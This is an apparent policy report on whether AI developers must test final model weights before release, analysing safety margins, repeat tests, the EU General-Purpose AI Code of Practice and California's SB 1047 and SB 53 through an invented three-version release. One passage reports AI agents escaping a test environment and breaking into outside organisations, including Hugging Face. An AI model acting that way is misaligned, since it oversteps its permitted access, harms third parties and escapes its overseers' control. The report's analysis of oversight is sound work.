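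This reasoning only works if both results describe the same model. In the invented release, A's score of 61% suggests no dangerous abilities, and B's refusal tests suggest reliable refusals. Together they seem to put the model in the safest case. But if B would have scored 72%, it has dangerous abilities that it reliably refuses to use, and publishing its weights would be a serious mistake, even though each test was accurate for the version tested.

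A final-weights rule would still leave some room for judgment, because the developer would also need a helpful-only version, which has different weights. McCaslin and colleagues observe that on two chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without, which suggests that training a model to comply can damage its performance. A workable rule would therefore require a helpful-only version made from the final weights and a check that the extra training had not damaged performance. The comparison on harmless subjects that Bowen and colleagues' definition implies would serve as that check.

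### A four-week suite and a new candidate every week

The main argument against a strict rule is that testing can take longer than producing a new release candidate. If a full suite of tests takes 20 business days, a period that also appears in the EU Code of Practice, and post-training yields a new candidate every week, four newer candidates will exist by the time the results for one arrive. The developer then has roughly four choices.

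| Approach | Time for testing | Age of the weights at release | Post-training since the full tests began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze one candidate, test it and release it | 20 business days | 4 weeks | None |
| Run the full suite on every candidate | 20 business days each, with four suites running at once | 4 weeks | None |
| Shorten the suite to fit between candidates | 5 business days | 1 week | None |
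| Test one candidate in full and release the newest | 20 business days | New | 4 weeks |

During a freeze, the developer can go on training a copy of the model while the testers work on the frozen one, so research doesn't stop. If the company follows the same routine for every model, it can release models just as often as before, each about four weeks later than it otherwise would. That delay is a real disadvantage in a competitive market, but it doesn't grow with each release.

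Running the suite on every candidate takes four times as many testers and four times as much computing power, and it saves no time because each candidate still waits four weeks for its results. It would help only if the developer wanted to choose among several fully tested candidates. Shortening the suite would let the developer test the right version, but poorly, because testers would have only a quarter of the time.

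Repairs are a bigger problem for the freeze. If testers report a fault on day 21 and engineers need a week of training to fix it, the corrected version appears on day 28. A strict rule would require the full suite to be run again, ending on day 56. A second fault, found and fixed on the same schedule, would move the end to day 84. The developer would have a reason to leave small faults unfixed, or to work around them with a classifier or a system prompt, which don't change the weights.

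A strict rule to test final weights could discourage late safety fixes. In the last 22 days before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI corrected weak refusals that SecureBio had found in the model. The correction may not have changed the weights. If it did, a strict rule with a 20-business-day test suite would have made OpenAI either postpone the release or ship the uncorrected version.

Some tests also take far longer than four weeks or cost too much to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum describes studies in which novices attempt a simulated attack, some with a model's help and some without. It calls these studies the most realistic method but extremely resource-intensive, and suggests running them periodically on representative models instead of before each release. If a rule required every test to use the final weights, developers would probably drop the slowest tests, which are often the most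 informative. A final-weights rule therefore needs to specify which tests it covers.

Testing final weights would also leave some dangers unaddressed, because final weights exist only at the end of development. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasts AI with products such as cars, where the main risk is to the consumer and a test before sale makes sense. A company can misuse a model internally, or thieves can steal it, before any release. Those dangers require earlier tests whatever the rule on final weights, and the earlier tests compete with final-weight tests for the same testers.

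### A safety margin for version B

The easiest way to rely on A's result is to leave a large enough margin below the alarm level, which requires no further testing or delay. A scored 61% and the alarm level is 70%, so B could score almost nine points higher than A without reaching it.

But the same nine points have to cover several uncertainties. In its August template, METR asks for margins that allow for improvements after the evaluation, tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that might not work. The Frontier Model Forum adds that users often find better prompts and tools soon after a release. If the developer allows five points for better prompts and tools and three for sampling error in A's score, only one point is left for five weeks of post-training.

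A developer can estimate how much it needs from experience. In the April edition, METR suggests basing numerical margins on how accurate past evaluations turned out to be. If this developer's previous models gained up to four points over a similar period, it should reserve four points. The total is then 12, more than the nine available, and A's result isn't enough to justify releasing B. (Adding the allowances is the cautious method. If the errors are independent, they are unlikely all to be at their worst at once.)

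Past models are a poor guide when the training method changes. A new kind of reinforcement learning, for example, might change the score by much more than four points. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends testing smaller or weaker models to forecast how scores rise with effective compute. Such forecasts would help more with a larger pretraining run than with post-training.

### A short repeat test

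The developer has a week between finishing B and releasing it, and spends that week on refusal tests. It could also rerun the automated capability tests, which the Frontier Model Forum says take days. If B would score 72%, rerunning those tests is the only middle option that could reveal the score before release.

A repeat test works only if it can detect the change. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case where one didn't. OpenAI tested o1 and its successor o3 on a set of virology questions in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used its recommended format, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The question sets differed slightly, and o1 and o3 are separate models rather than checkpoints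 of one model. But the easier single-answer format had apparently stopped registering improvement, and it hid a nine-point gap.

Cutting the number of questions also makes the score depend more on chance. If the developer gives B 100 random questions from a much larger test and B's true score is 72%, B will still score below 70% about three times in ten. If its true score is 60%, it will score 70% or higher, a false alarm, only about once in 40 attempts. Automated questions take little time to run, so the developer should run the whole test more than once and save time by leaving out the human studies.

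Refusals can also distort the comparison. B may have had more safety training than A, so a drop from 61% to 55% could mean that B has less knowledge or that it refuses more often. To find out which, the developer would need to test a helpful-only version of B with the same prompts and tools it used for A. Building that version within a week may be the hardest part of the exercise.

The developer also has to decide beforehand what counts as a material change. It might commit to running the full suite if B differs from A by more than three points. A score of 66% would then delay the release to day 63, even though it is below the alarm threshold. Without such a commitment, staff would have to interpret that 66% a day or two before launch. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report whether they chose their score thresholds before or after running a test.

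METR's August template allows lighter testing of a new model if it scores no higher than an already assessed model on suitable quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also find no materially new route to harm and know of no other change that could foreseeably increase the risk. METR wrote these conditions for comparing a new model with one that has been through the full process, but they would also suit A and B.

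### A written justification

OpenAI made this kind of case for o1. For B, a developer might write that the last five weeks of post-training improved coding and instruction following, that the training data contained no new biology, and that A's result therefore still holds.

This takes almost no effort and gives other people specific claims to dispute. A regulator could ask for the training data, or an outside biologist could question whether skills learned in coding might help the model plan experiments. It also records who made the decision and why, which matters if the model is later found to be more capable than the company expected.

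But such a justification can reach a wrong conclusion from true facts. For example, training on long coding tasks might improve a model's general reasoning and, with it, its answers to hard biology questions. The justification also comes from company employees defending a release that the company wants, and outsiders usually can't see the training data.

A good justification would therefore state what evidence would overturn it, such as a rise of more than three points on a named benchmark. Developers didn't usually do this. Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM criteria and found that none gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions about the model's abilities.

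### Disclosure

The developer could publish A's 61% and state that the score comes from a checkpoint saved 42 days before release, that post-training continued for five more weeks, and that no capability tests were run on B. Readers would no longer mistake the number for a measurement of B, and outside researchers would know that B was worth testing. Having to disclose this might also persuade the company to repeat the test on B.

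Disclosure doesn't show how B would score, though, and it comes at release. If outsiders then find a problem, a developer that offers B only through its own servers can still withdraw it or add safeguards, but one that has published the weights can't get them back.

A developer can also satisfy a disclosure rule by saying very little. Under STREAM, the invented developer would get half a point for stating that A was not the deployed version and which safeguards were in place. It could get the full point by adding that B is probably slightly more capable. That sentence might be only an honest guess, but it would earn the same mark as a careful comparison of both versions on a difficult benchmark. A stricter requirement would make sense once there is an established way to estimate the difference in capability.

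Voluntary reporting was patchy in 2025. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable STREAM criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any benchmark. These reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't breaking a commitment to follow it. But the scores suggest that developers leave out a good deal of information when nobody asks for it.

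### Using them together

These measures work better together because a repeat test can supply the evidence that a margin or a justification lacks. The developer could run its slow human studies on A from day 0 to day 28, then run the full automated suite on a helpful-only version of B between day 35 and day 42. If B scored 60%, the developer could release on time, and the model report would give both results and the version tested for each. If B scored 72%, the developer would learn this before release.

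How far a repeat test can be relied on depends on how close the model's score is to the alarm threshold. For a model that scores 30%, an imperfect repeat test is probably good enough, since it would do harm only if it missed an enormous jump. At 61%, a moderate error could hide a dangerous model, so a full test of the final weights seems worth a three-week delay.

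## 2025 to 2026: the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains most of the measures from those proposals: a safety margin, short repeat tests, a written justification and disclosure. Unlike the proposals, it is backed by a law. No clause requires a developer to test the exact final weights before release, but several together make it hard to justify releasing new weights without any evidence of what they can do.

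### Article 55 and the effect of signing

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 (reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*) requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use, report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattacks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

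Article 55 doesn't specify which version of a model to evaluate, or when, but the Code gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out in March, and the final text followed on 10 July. In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out how a provider can meet Article 55. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

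Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of such a model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), signing mainly changes how the Commission supervises a company. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their efforts in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information, including about changes to its models.

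Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, as Samwald and colleagues state. A signatory can also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### One model from pretraining onwards

The Commission's guidelines, published eight days after the Code, treat everything a provider makes from one large pretraining run as a single model. The model's lifecycle begins when that run starts, and any later development by the provider, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle". Versions A, B and C in the invented release are therefore one model, even if the developer sells C under a new name.

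According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft and the final guidelines, the final version is firmer on this point and says explicitly that a provider's own later work never creates a new model. A modification by another company creates a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

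Under this broad definition, a provider cannot escape its duties by relabelling a version. The Commission expects risk assessment to continue throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and "before key decisions", which surely include releasing B.

But the definition also weakens any rule that applies only before a model is placed on the market. The Act defines this as the first time a model becomes available in the EU, so releasing later versions from the same pretraining run doesn't count. The invented developer places its model on the market on day 42, when it releases B. When it releases C three months later, only the Code's rules for existing models can require new tests.

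The definition may also postpone some duties. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, and the guidelines apply this deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Read literally, that could include a version released in late 2026 if an earlier version from the same pretraining run was on the market before 2 August 2025.

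The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk.

### Which versions count as "the model"

The Code's glossary allows for many versions of one model, such as versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. "Model" refers to whichever versions are relevant in context. In risk assessment, it generally means all versions that "in aggregate, constitute the systemic risk(s) stemming from the model". These include:

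- the most advanced versions;
- the same versions with few or no safeguards;
- widely used versions.

Samwald and colleagues define "including" as introducing a minimum, so a provider would need a good reason to leave out any of these. B will be the developer's most advanced version of this model and, after release, a widely used one. A helpful-only version of B would be B with few or no safeguards. Checkpoint A fits none of the descriptions, because B is more advanced and users will never get A.

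The definition therefore makes B the main subject of the assessment. But a developer could assess B without testing it, by arguing from A's results, and the glossary doesn't rule this out.

A separate rule applies when a provider compares two models, for example to claim an exemption. "Model" then means a single version.

### Light tests and a full assessment

Measure 1.2 sets up two levels of testing, an arrangement that METR's August 2025 template also uses.

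Throughout a model's lifecycle, signatories must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable trigger points. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Triggers can be based on, for example, elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, the compute used for answering, or the tools a model can use. Each signatory chooses its own triggers and justifies them in its framework. A signatory that chose the end of each post-training phase would have to run a light test on B, but one that chose every doubling of training compute might not.

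The full assessment has four steps. The signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them (partly by running evaluations), and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. A signatory must complete this process before it places the model on the market and repeat it when the Code's update rules require.

The word "before" doesn't limit how old a result can be. Evaluations that ended on day 28 came before a release on day 42, and so did any that the developer ran a year earlier. The limit comes from the rule that a provider need not duplicate parts of its earlier assessments "that are still appropriate". If A's 61% is still appropriate evidence about B, the invented developer doesn't have to repeat the test.

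The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, but the Code gives no method for applying that definition. It sets no maximum age for a test result, no limit on further training after the test and no benchmark comparison to show whether an old result still holds. The provider first decides what is appropriate, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, can disagree later.

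The recitals, which guide how to read the Code, support both sides of such a disagreement. One says the Code should be interpreted in line with the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and another invokes the precautionary principle. Both favour a new test when there is doubt. But a third says scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and repeats that providers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. That recital helps a provider whose model scored far below the alarm level more than it helps the invented developer.

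### A safety margin without a number

Measure 4.1 requires companies to apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible changes in the model, including "capability improvements after the time of assessment". It must also allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities and for safeguards that attackers get around.

The drafters evidently expected some models to improve after their tests. This is evidence against reading the Code as strictly requiring tests of the final weights, but it isn't decisive. Even a provider that tested its final weights would need some margin, because users find better prompts and tools after release.

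Unlike Anthropic's first policy, the Code gives no figure for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk". It does list the accuracy of similar past assessments as a consideration. The invented developer had a margin of nine points and needed 12. Measure 4.1 covers all the uncertainties behind that estimate, so the developer would struggle to justify nine points without new evidence about B.

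### What the model report must contain

Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe the versions that are, or soon will be, on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ. The report must therefore cover B, but it needs to cover A only if somebody is using it, for example inside the company.

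A would appear among the test results instead. Under Measure 7.3, a provider must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It must also explain how testers drew out the model's abilities and how scores compare "across the model versions". That comparison requires matching each score to a version, so this is the closest the Code comes to requiring a provider to name the version it tested. But Measure 7.3 doesn't require a score for every version, so a provider with capability scores only for A would have nothing to compare them with.

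The STREAM standard calls for an estimate of the difference between the tested and released versions. The Code doesn't require one, but Measure 7.2 may have a similar effect. A provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain its safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". To justify releasing B based on A's test results, the developer would have to explain why five more weeks of post-training don't matter and what change in B would invalidate its justification. The AI Office could then ask whether anyone had checked for that change.

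Measure 7.3 also requires the report to describe in general terms how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. C falls within that period, so the AI Office should know roughly what to expect before C exists.

### Deliberate changes to a released model

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, new tools or more computation for answering. A change can therefore count even if the weights stay the same. The grounds for an update also require a new full assessment. (OpenAI has since restated these rules for its own models.)

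The provider must complete the assessment and update the report before releasing a change it made deliberately. In other cases, such as an incident or the discovery of a better test, the provider has a reasonable time to complete the update.

This is the Code's firmest rule on testing a changed model before release. If three months of post-training had materially improved C's abilities, the developer would have to finish a full assessment before releasing C to users. But a deliberate change requires a full assessment only if the provider has reason to think that the change undermines its earlier justification, and it may not know that without a test. OpenAI's 2025 framework has the same difficulty with incremental updates.

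The Code eases this problem in two ways. The light tests under Measure 1.2 can supply the missing evidence if one of the company's trigger points falls between the two versions. Measure 7.6 also covers capabilities that "will change materially", so a developer that expects its training to make C much better at biology can't wait for proof that it has.

It is less clear whether Measure 7.6 applies to the step from A to B, because the measure covers changes made after a provider has written its report. If the developer had completed a report on day 30 using A's results, B would be a deliberate change to the model in that report. If it waited until day 41 to write the report, there would be no earlier report to update. The timing probably makes little practical difference, since the developer must justify B's release either way.

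Measure 7.6 also requires a signatory to give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. An update to the day-42 report would be due around day 225, long after C's release around day 130. The provider can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will reach the market within a month, or if the model qualifies for the Code's exemption for similarly safe models.

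### Time for testers and late reports

Appendix 3.4 requires providers to give testers enough time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse their evaluations. Samwald and colleagues give "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The hypothetical developer allowed 20 business days for A but only one week between finishing B and releasing it.

One week may still be enough for B. The 20 days include designing and debugging the tests, and the time needed also depends on how new the method is. A team that has just run the same tests on A could argue that it needs less time for B. The guideline also applies only to evaluations in the full assessment, and a light test at a trigger point can take a day.

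Testers should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, "if it exists". The Code doesn't explicitly require the developer to build one from B. It does require testers to be as skilled at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers they are concerned about, and it mentions fine-tuning as one technique. If a model refuses most biology questions, meeting this requirement may amount to building a helpful-only version.

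Measure 7.7 requires a provider to give the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the market. The provider can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to describe the versions or compare their scores. The AI Office might therefore have a justification for B for up to three weeks without knowing that the scores behind it came from A.

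Fifteen business days after the invented release is day 63, the same day a full repeat of the evaluations on B would end. The Code still doesn't allow the developer to release B on day 42, test it afterwards and deliver everything on day 63. Measure 7.7 postpones the delivery of the report, but Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment before the model reaches the market.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

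Appendix 2 reduces some duties for a model that is no more dangerous than an older "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

For the risk in question, the new model must then meet the same three conditions as in METR's August template. It must have no materially different route to harm, score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks (within a negligible margin of error), and have no other known difference that could materially increase the risk. The provider can disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

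A model that qualifies for the exemption doesn't need independent external evaluators. If it qualifies for every identified risk, it also doesn't need the six-monthly report. The provider need not publish a summary of its report either. The provider must still complete the full assessment before placing the model on the market, but can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

In the invented release, the developer probably couldn't use A as the reference for B, because A has never been on the market and the AI Office has received no report on it. B could be the reference for C once B had been through the full process.

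To claim the exemption for C, the developer would have to run benchmarks on C itself, because the comparison is between single versions. The exemption is therefore stricter about versions than the main rules. Under the main rules, a provider can argue without new benchmark scores that an old result is "still appropriate", but to use the exemption it needs scores from the new version to show that this version is "similarly safe or safer".

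Models from before July 2025 can be reference models without having gone through the Code's full assessment, so a comparison with one of them may rest on much less original testing. The provider must still have no reasonable grounds to believe that the older model's risks are unacceptable.

### How close the Code comes to a final-weights rule

On a permissive reading of the Code, a provider can test one version of a model, continue training it, and release the later version based on the earlier test results. The Code's glossary defines neither "checkpoint" nor "final weights". Measure 1.2 lets providers reuse earlier work and choose their own trigger points. Measure 4.1 allows for improvements after testing, and Measure 7.6 applies only to material changes.

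Only one clause, in Measure 3.5, singles out released versions for outside testing, and it takes effect after release, when the public already has B. It requires a provider to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can then examine B itself and publish what they find, and the provider can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

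A more demanding reading is based on the glossary, where the model that a provider must assess includes its most advanced version, with and without safeguards, which is B. Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations of "the model's capabilities". If "model" has the same meaning there, the provider must evaluate B's capabilities before release. It can use A's results only as far as they are still appropriate for B, and it needs evidence that they are. The justification in the model report must also hold for B, because B is the version that creates the risk.

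This reading fits the Code's purpose better. The permissive reading would let a provider meet the requirement for a pre-release assessment by testing a model that differs from the released one in unknown ways. A safety margin is of little use if nobody has estimated how large a change it has to cover.

Even the demanding reading doesn't require a full set of tests on the exact final weights. If it did, the permission to reuse earlier work would have little effect before a release. Providers would also have to run full evaluations on every relevant combination of fine-tuning, tools and safeguards, which no company could do. The Code clearly supports, at most, a duty to have evidence about the released version and to test again if that evidence suggests a material change. A developer could probably meet this duty with a good automated test of B.

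### Versions A, B and C under the Code

| Version | Permissive reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full evaluations from day 0 to day 28 | The same, but the results count for B only if they still apply |
| B | Release on day 42 after refusal tests, with a safety margin and a written argument based on A | Automated capability tests before release; further evaluations if A's results no longer hold |
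| C | No new test unless a trigger point is due or the developer has reason to expect a material change | Light tests before release; a full assessment first if they show a material change |

If B would score 60% on the biology test, the developer could release it on day 42 under either reading. The demanding reading would require a few days of automated testing, which would fit between day 35 and day 42.

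If B would score 72%, the developer finds out before release under the demanding reading. Measure 4.2 then prevents it from proceeding until it has made the risks acceptable, which might require stronger safeguards and another round of assessment. Under the permissive reading, the score might go unnoticed until outside evaluators test the released version. Their result would give the developer reasonable grounds to update its report. It might then have to restrict or recall B, if it hadn't published the weights.

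Whether C qualifies as similarly safe depends more on how much its abilities have changed. If B scored 60% and C would score 61%, C could probably qualify. At 66%, the gain would clearly be larger than a negligible margin of error. It would also use up more than half of B's ten-point margin below 70%, and the justification in the day-42 report rested on that margin. The better interpretation therefore seems to be that C needs a full assessment before release, though the developer might still argue that the risk hadn't materially increased because the score remained below 70%.

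### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office gets the model report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It can also ask for a detailed description of the evaluations, which the provider must keep for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. If the report is complete, officials should be able to work out that the 61% score is A's and that nobody ran capability tests on B.

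The public may learn much less, because under Measure 10.2 signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and of the safeguards, but signatories can remove details that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Measure 10.2 doesn't mention model versions.

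The developer could therefore tell the AI Office that it tested A, and tell the public only that the model was below the alarm level. The developer makes the first decision about what to publish, though outside researchers could reasonably argue that they need to know about the mismatch to assess the risk, which would bring it within the wording of Measure 10.2.

The Model Documentation Form in the Code's Transparency chapter wouldn't solve this problem. It helps providers meet the documentation duties in Article 53 of the Act, which are separate from the evaluation duties in Article 55. The European Commission also expects one set of documentation for each model, kept up to date throughout its lifecycle, and A, B and C are all one model. Even if the form identified B exactly, a reader would also need the test results to see that the capability tests had used A.

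### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission couldn't punish a provider for breaching these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office still prefers to begin with technical discussions and uses its formal powers where those aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

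The Commission's power to examine models could settle a dispute over versions. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. It can also ask for the same level of access as the company's employees have, and require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Because the Commission treats all versions from one pretraining run as one model, it could plausibly ask for both A and B and run the same test on each, provided the developer had kept A.

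The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests addressed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Neither account mentions a question about mismatches between the tested and final versions of a model, though a question about external evaluation could easily lead to one about which version the evaluators had.

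The best-known cases concern AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not the testing of final weights. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. Constantin recounts that one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

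The investigation may still affect the rules on versions, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If that exclusion is broad, the Commission may have little power over checkpoint A while the developer is still working on it. The Commission's guidelines support a narrower reading, since they start the lifecycle at pretraining and require continuous risk assessment from then on. The dispute matters less for B, because the Act clearly applies once B is on the market, and a developer that relied on A's results would have to produce them to defend the release.

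The public can't always find out which model versions are available in the EU. At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions were available.

The AI Office can issue guidance on the Code and will review it at least every two years. The Future of Life Institute has urged it to provide continuing guidance on complying with the safety chapter. None so far appears to address which version a provider must test. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, would be an obvious place to discuss this. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the safety topics at its July 2026 meeting were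 monitoring after release and clauses that let a company take more risk in response to its competitors. A short note from the AI Office on when old results are "still appropriate" would help more than either discussion, because whether a provider must test B depends mostly on that phrase.

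## 2024 to 2026: US state frontier AI laws

In the United States, binding rules on frontier models have come from the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to assess a model before using or releasing it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York have since enacted laws that instead require a large developer to publish its own policy on testing, follow it, and summarize the results when it releases a model. Neither law specifies which version of a model must be tested, so whether a developer must test the final weights depends mostly on what it has promised.

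### The duty to assess in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, with no cost test. Before releasing a model covered by SB 1047, a developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

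The developer had the same duty before using the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. In the invented release, if staff had started using version B for ordinary coding on day 36, the assessment would have been due by then, six days before B's public release.

Developers would also have had to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The records would probably have had to identify the tested version. Otherwise, an outsider who ran the same questions on B and got a different score could not tell whether the difference came from a different model or a faulty test.

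Even so, SB 1047 didn't clearly require developers to test the final weights. The duty to assess applied to "the covered model", and the bill put modified copies in a separate category, "covered model derivative". A developer could have argued that checkpoint A was the covered model and checkpoint B was only a derivative, so assessing A was enough.

Other clauses would have made this argument risky. The developer's testing procedure also had to evaluate derivatives, and the developer had to describe in detail how it assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, giving the model tools and removing its safeguards. The bill also banned the release of any covered model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If B posed such a risk, releasing it would have been unlawful even if A had passed its tests, though A's results might have helped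 the developer show that it had taken reasonable care.

SB 1047 also treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model that needed its own assessment if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That amount of computation was 30% of the threshold for a newly trained model, so many ordinary updates would have fallen below it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, he stressed that the rules had to be right and had a working group study the subject instead. The group's report, released in March 2025, became the basis of California's next bill. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of that bill, SB 1047 would have required risk assessments and safeguards before release, with third-party audits. The new bill kept the assessments only indirectly, and its final version dropped the audits.

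### Who and what SB 53 covers

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and reports that Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states.

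A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train one is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties related to testing apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The count of operations includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A model can therefore become a frontier model during post-training. Suppose the invented developer had used 9 × 10^25 operations by the time it saved checkpoint A and used another 1.5 × 10^25 before it finished version B. B would be a frontier model, at 1.05 × 10^26 operations, and A would not. The developer would have run its only capability tests on a version below the law's threshold and released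 one above it. (It would have been a frontier developer all along if it had planned to use that much.)

These are raw operations, not effective compute, so better algorithms don't affect the count.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to someone for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it doesn't count. A developer can therefore send A to outside testers, or let its own staff use B before release, without publishing anything. A preview for selected customers is harder to classify, because the developer might want both revenue and feedback from it.

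SB 53 separately requires a large developer to give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. If the invented developer had assessed B while only its staff were using it, officials might learn the result without the public ever seeing it.

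### A testing policy that the developer must follow

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the statute's term for a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them, applying safeguards based on the results, and using third parties to assess risks.

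The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". This is the closest that SB 53 comes to a rule on testing before release. But the clause sets no limit on how old the assessment can be or how much the model may have changed since, so a developer can review its assessment of an earlier version when it decides to deploy a later one.

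An earlier draft of SB 53, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required a large developer to describe "in specific detail" the testing procedures it used to assess catastrophic risks. It also required independent audits from 2030. The final law requires the developer only to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and does not require audits.

The words "comply with" do, however, turn a company's promises into legal duties. Releasing B after refusal tests alone would violate the law if the invented developer's framework promised an automated test suite on every release candidate, but not if it promised capability tests only at every doubling of effective compute.

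This gives companies a reason to promise less. If a company commits in its framework to testing final weights, each late fix to the model creates a legal risk that would be almost absent had it committed only to "appropriate testing". A company can also change its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the statute does not prevent it from releasing a model before it publishes the change.

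### When a model is "substantially modified"

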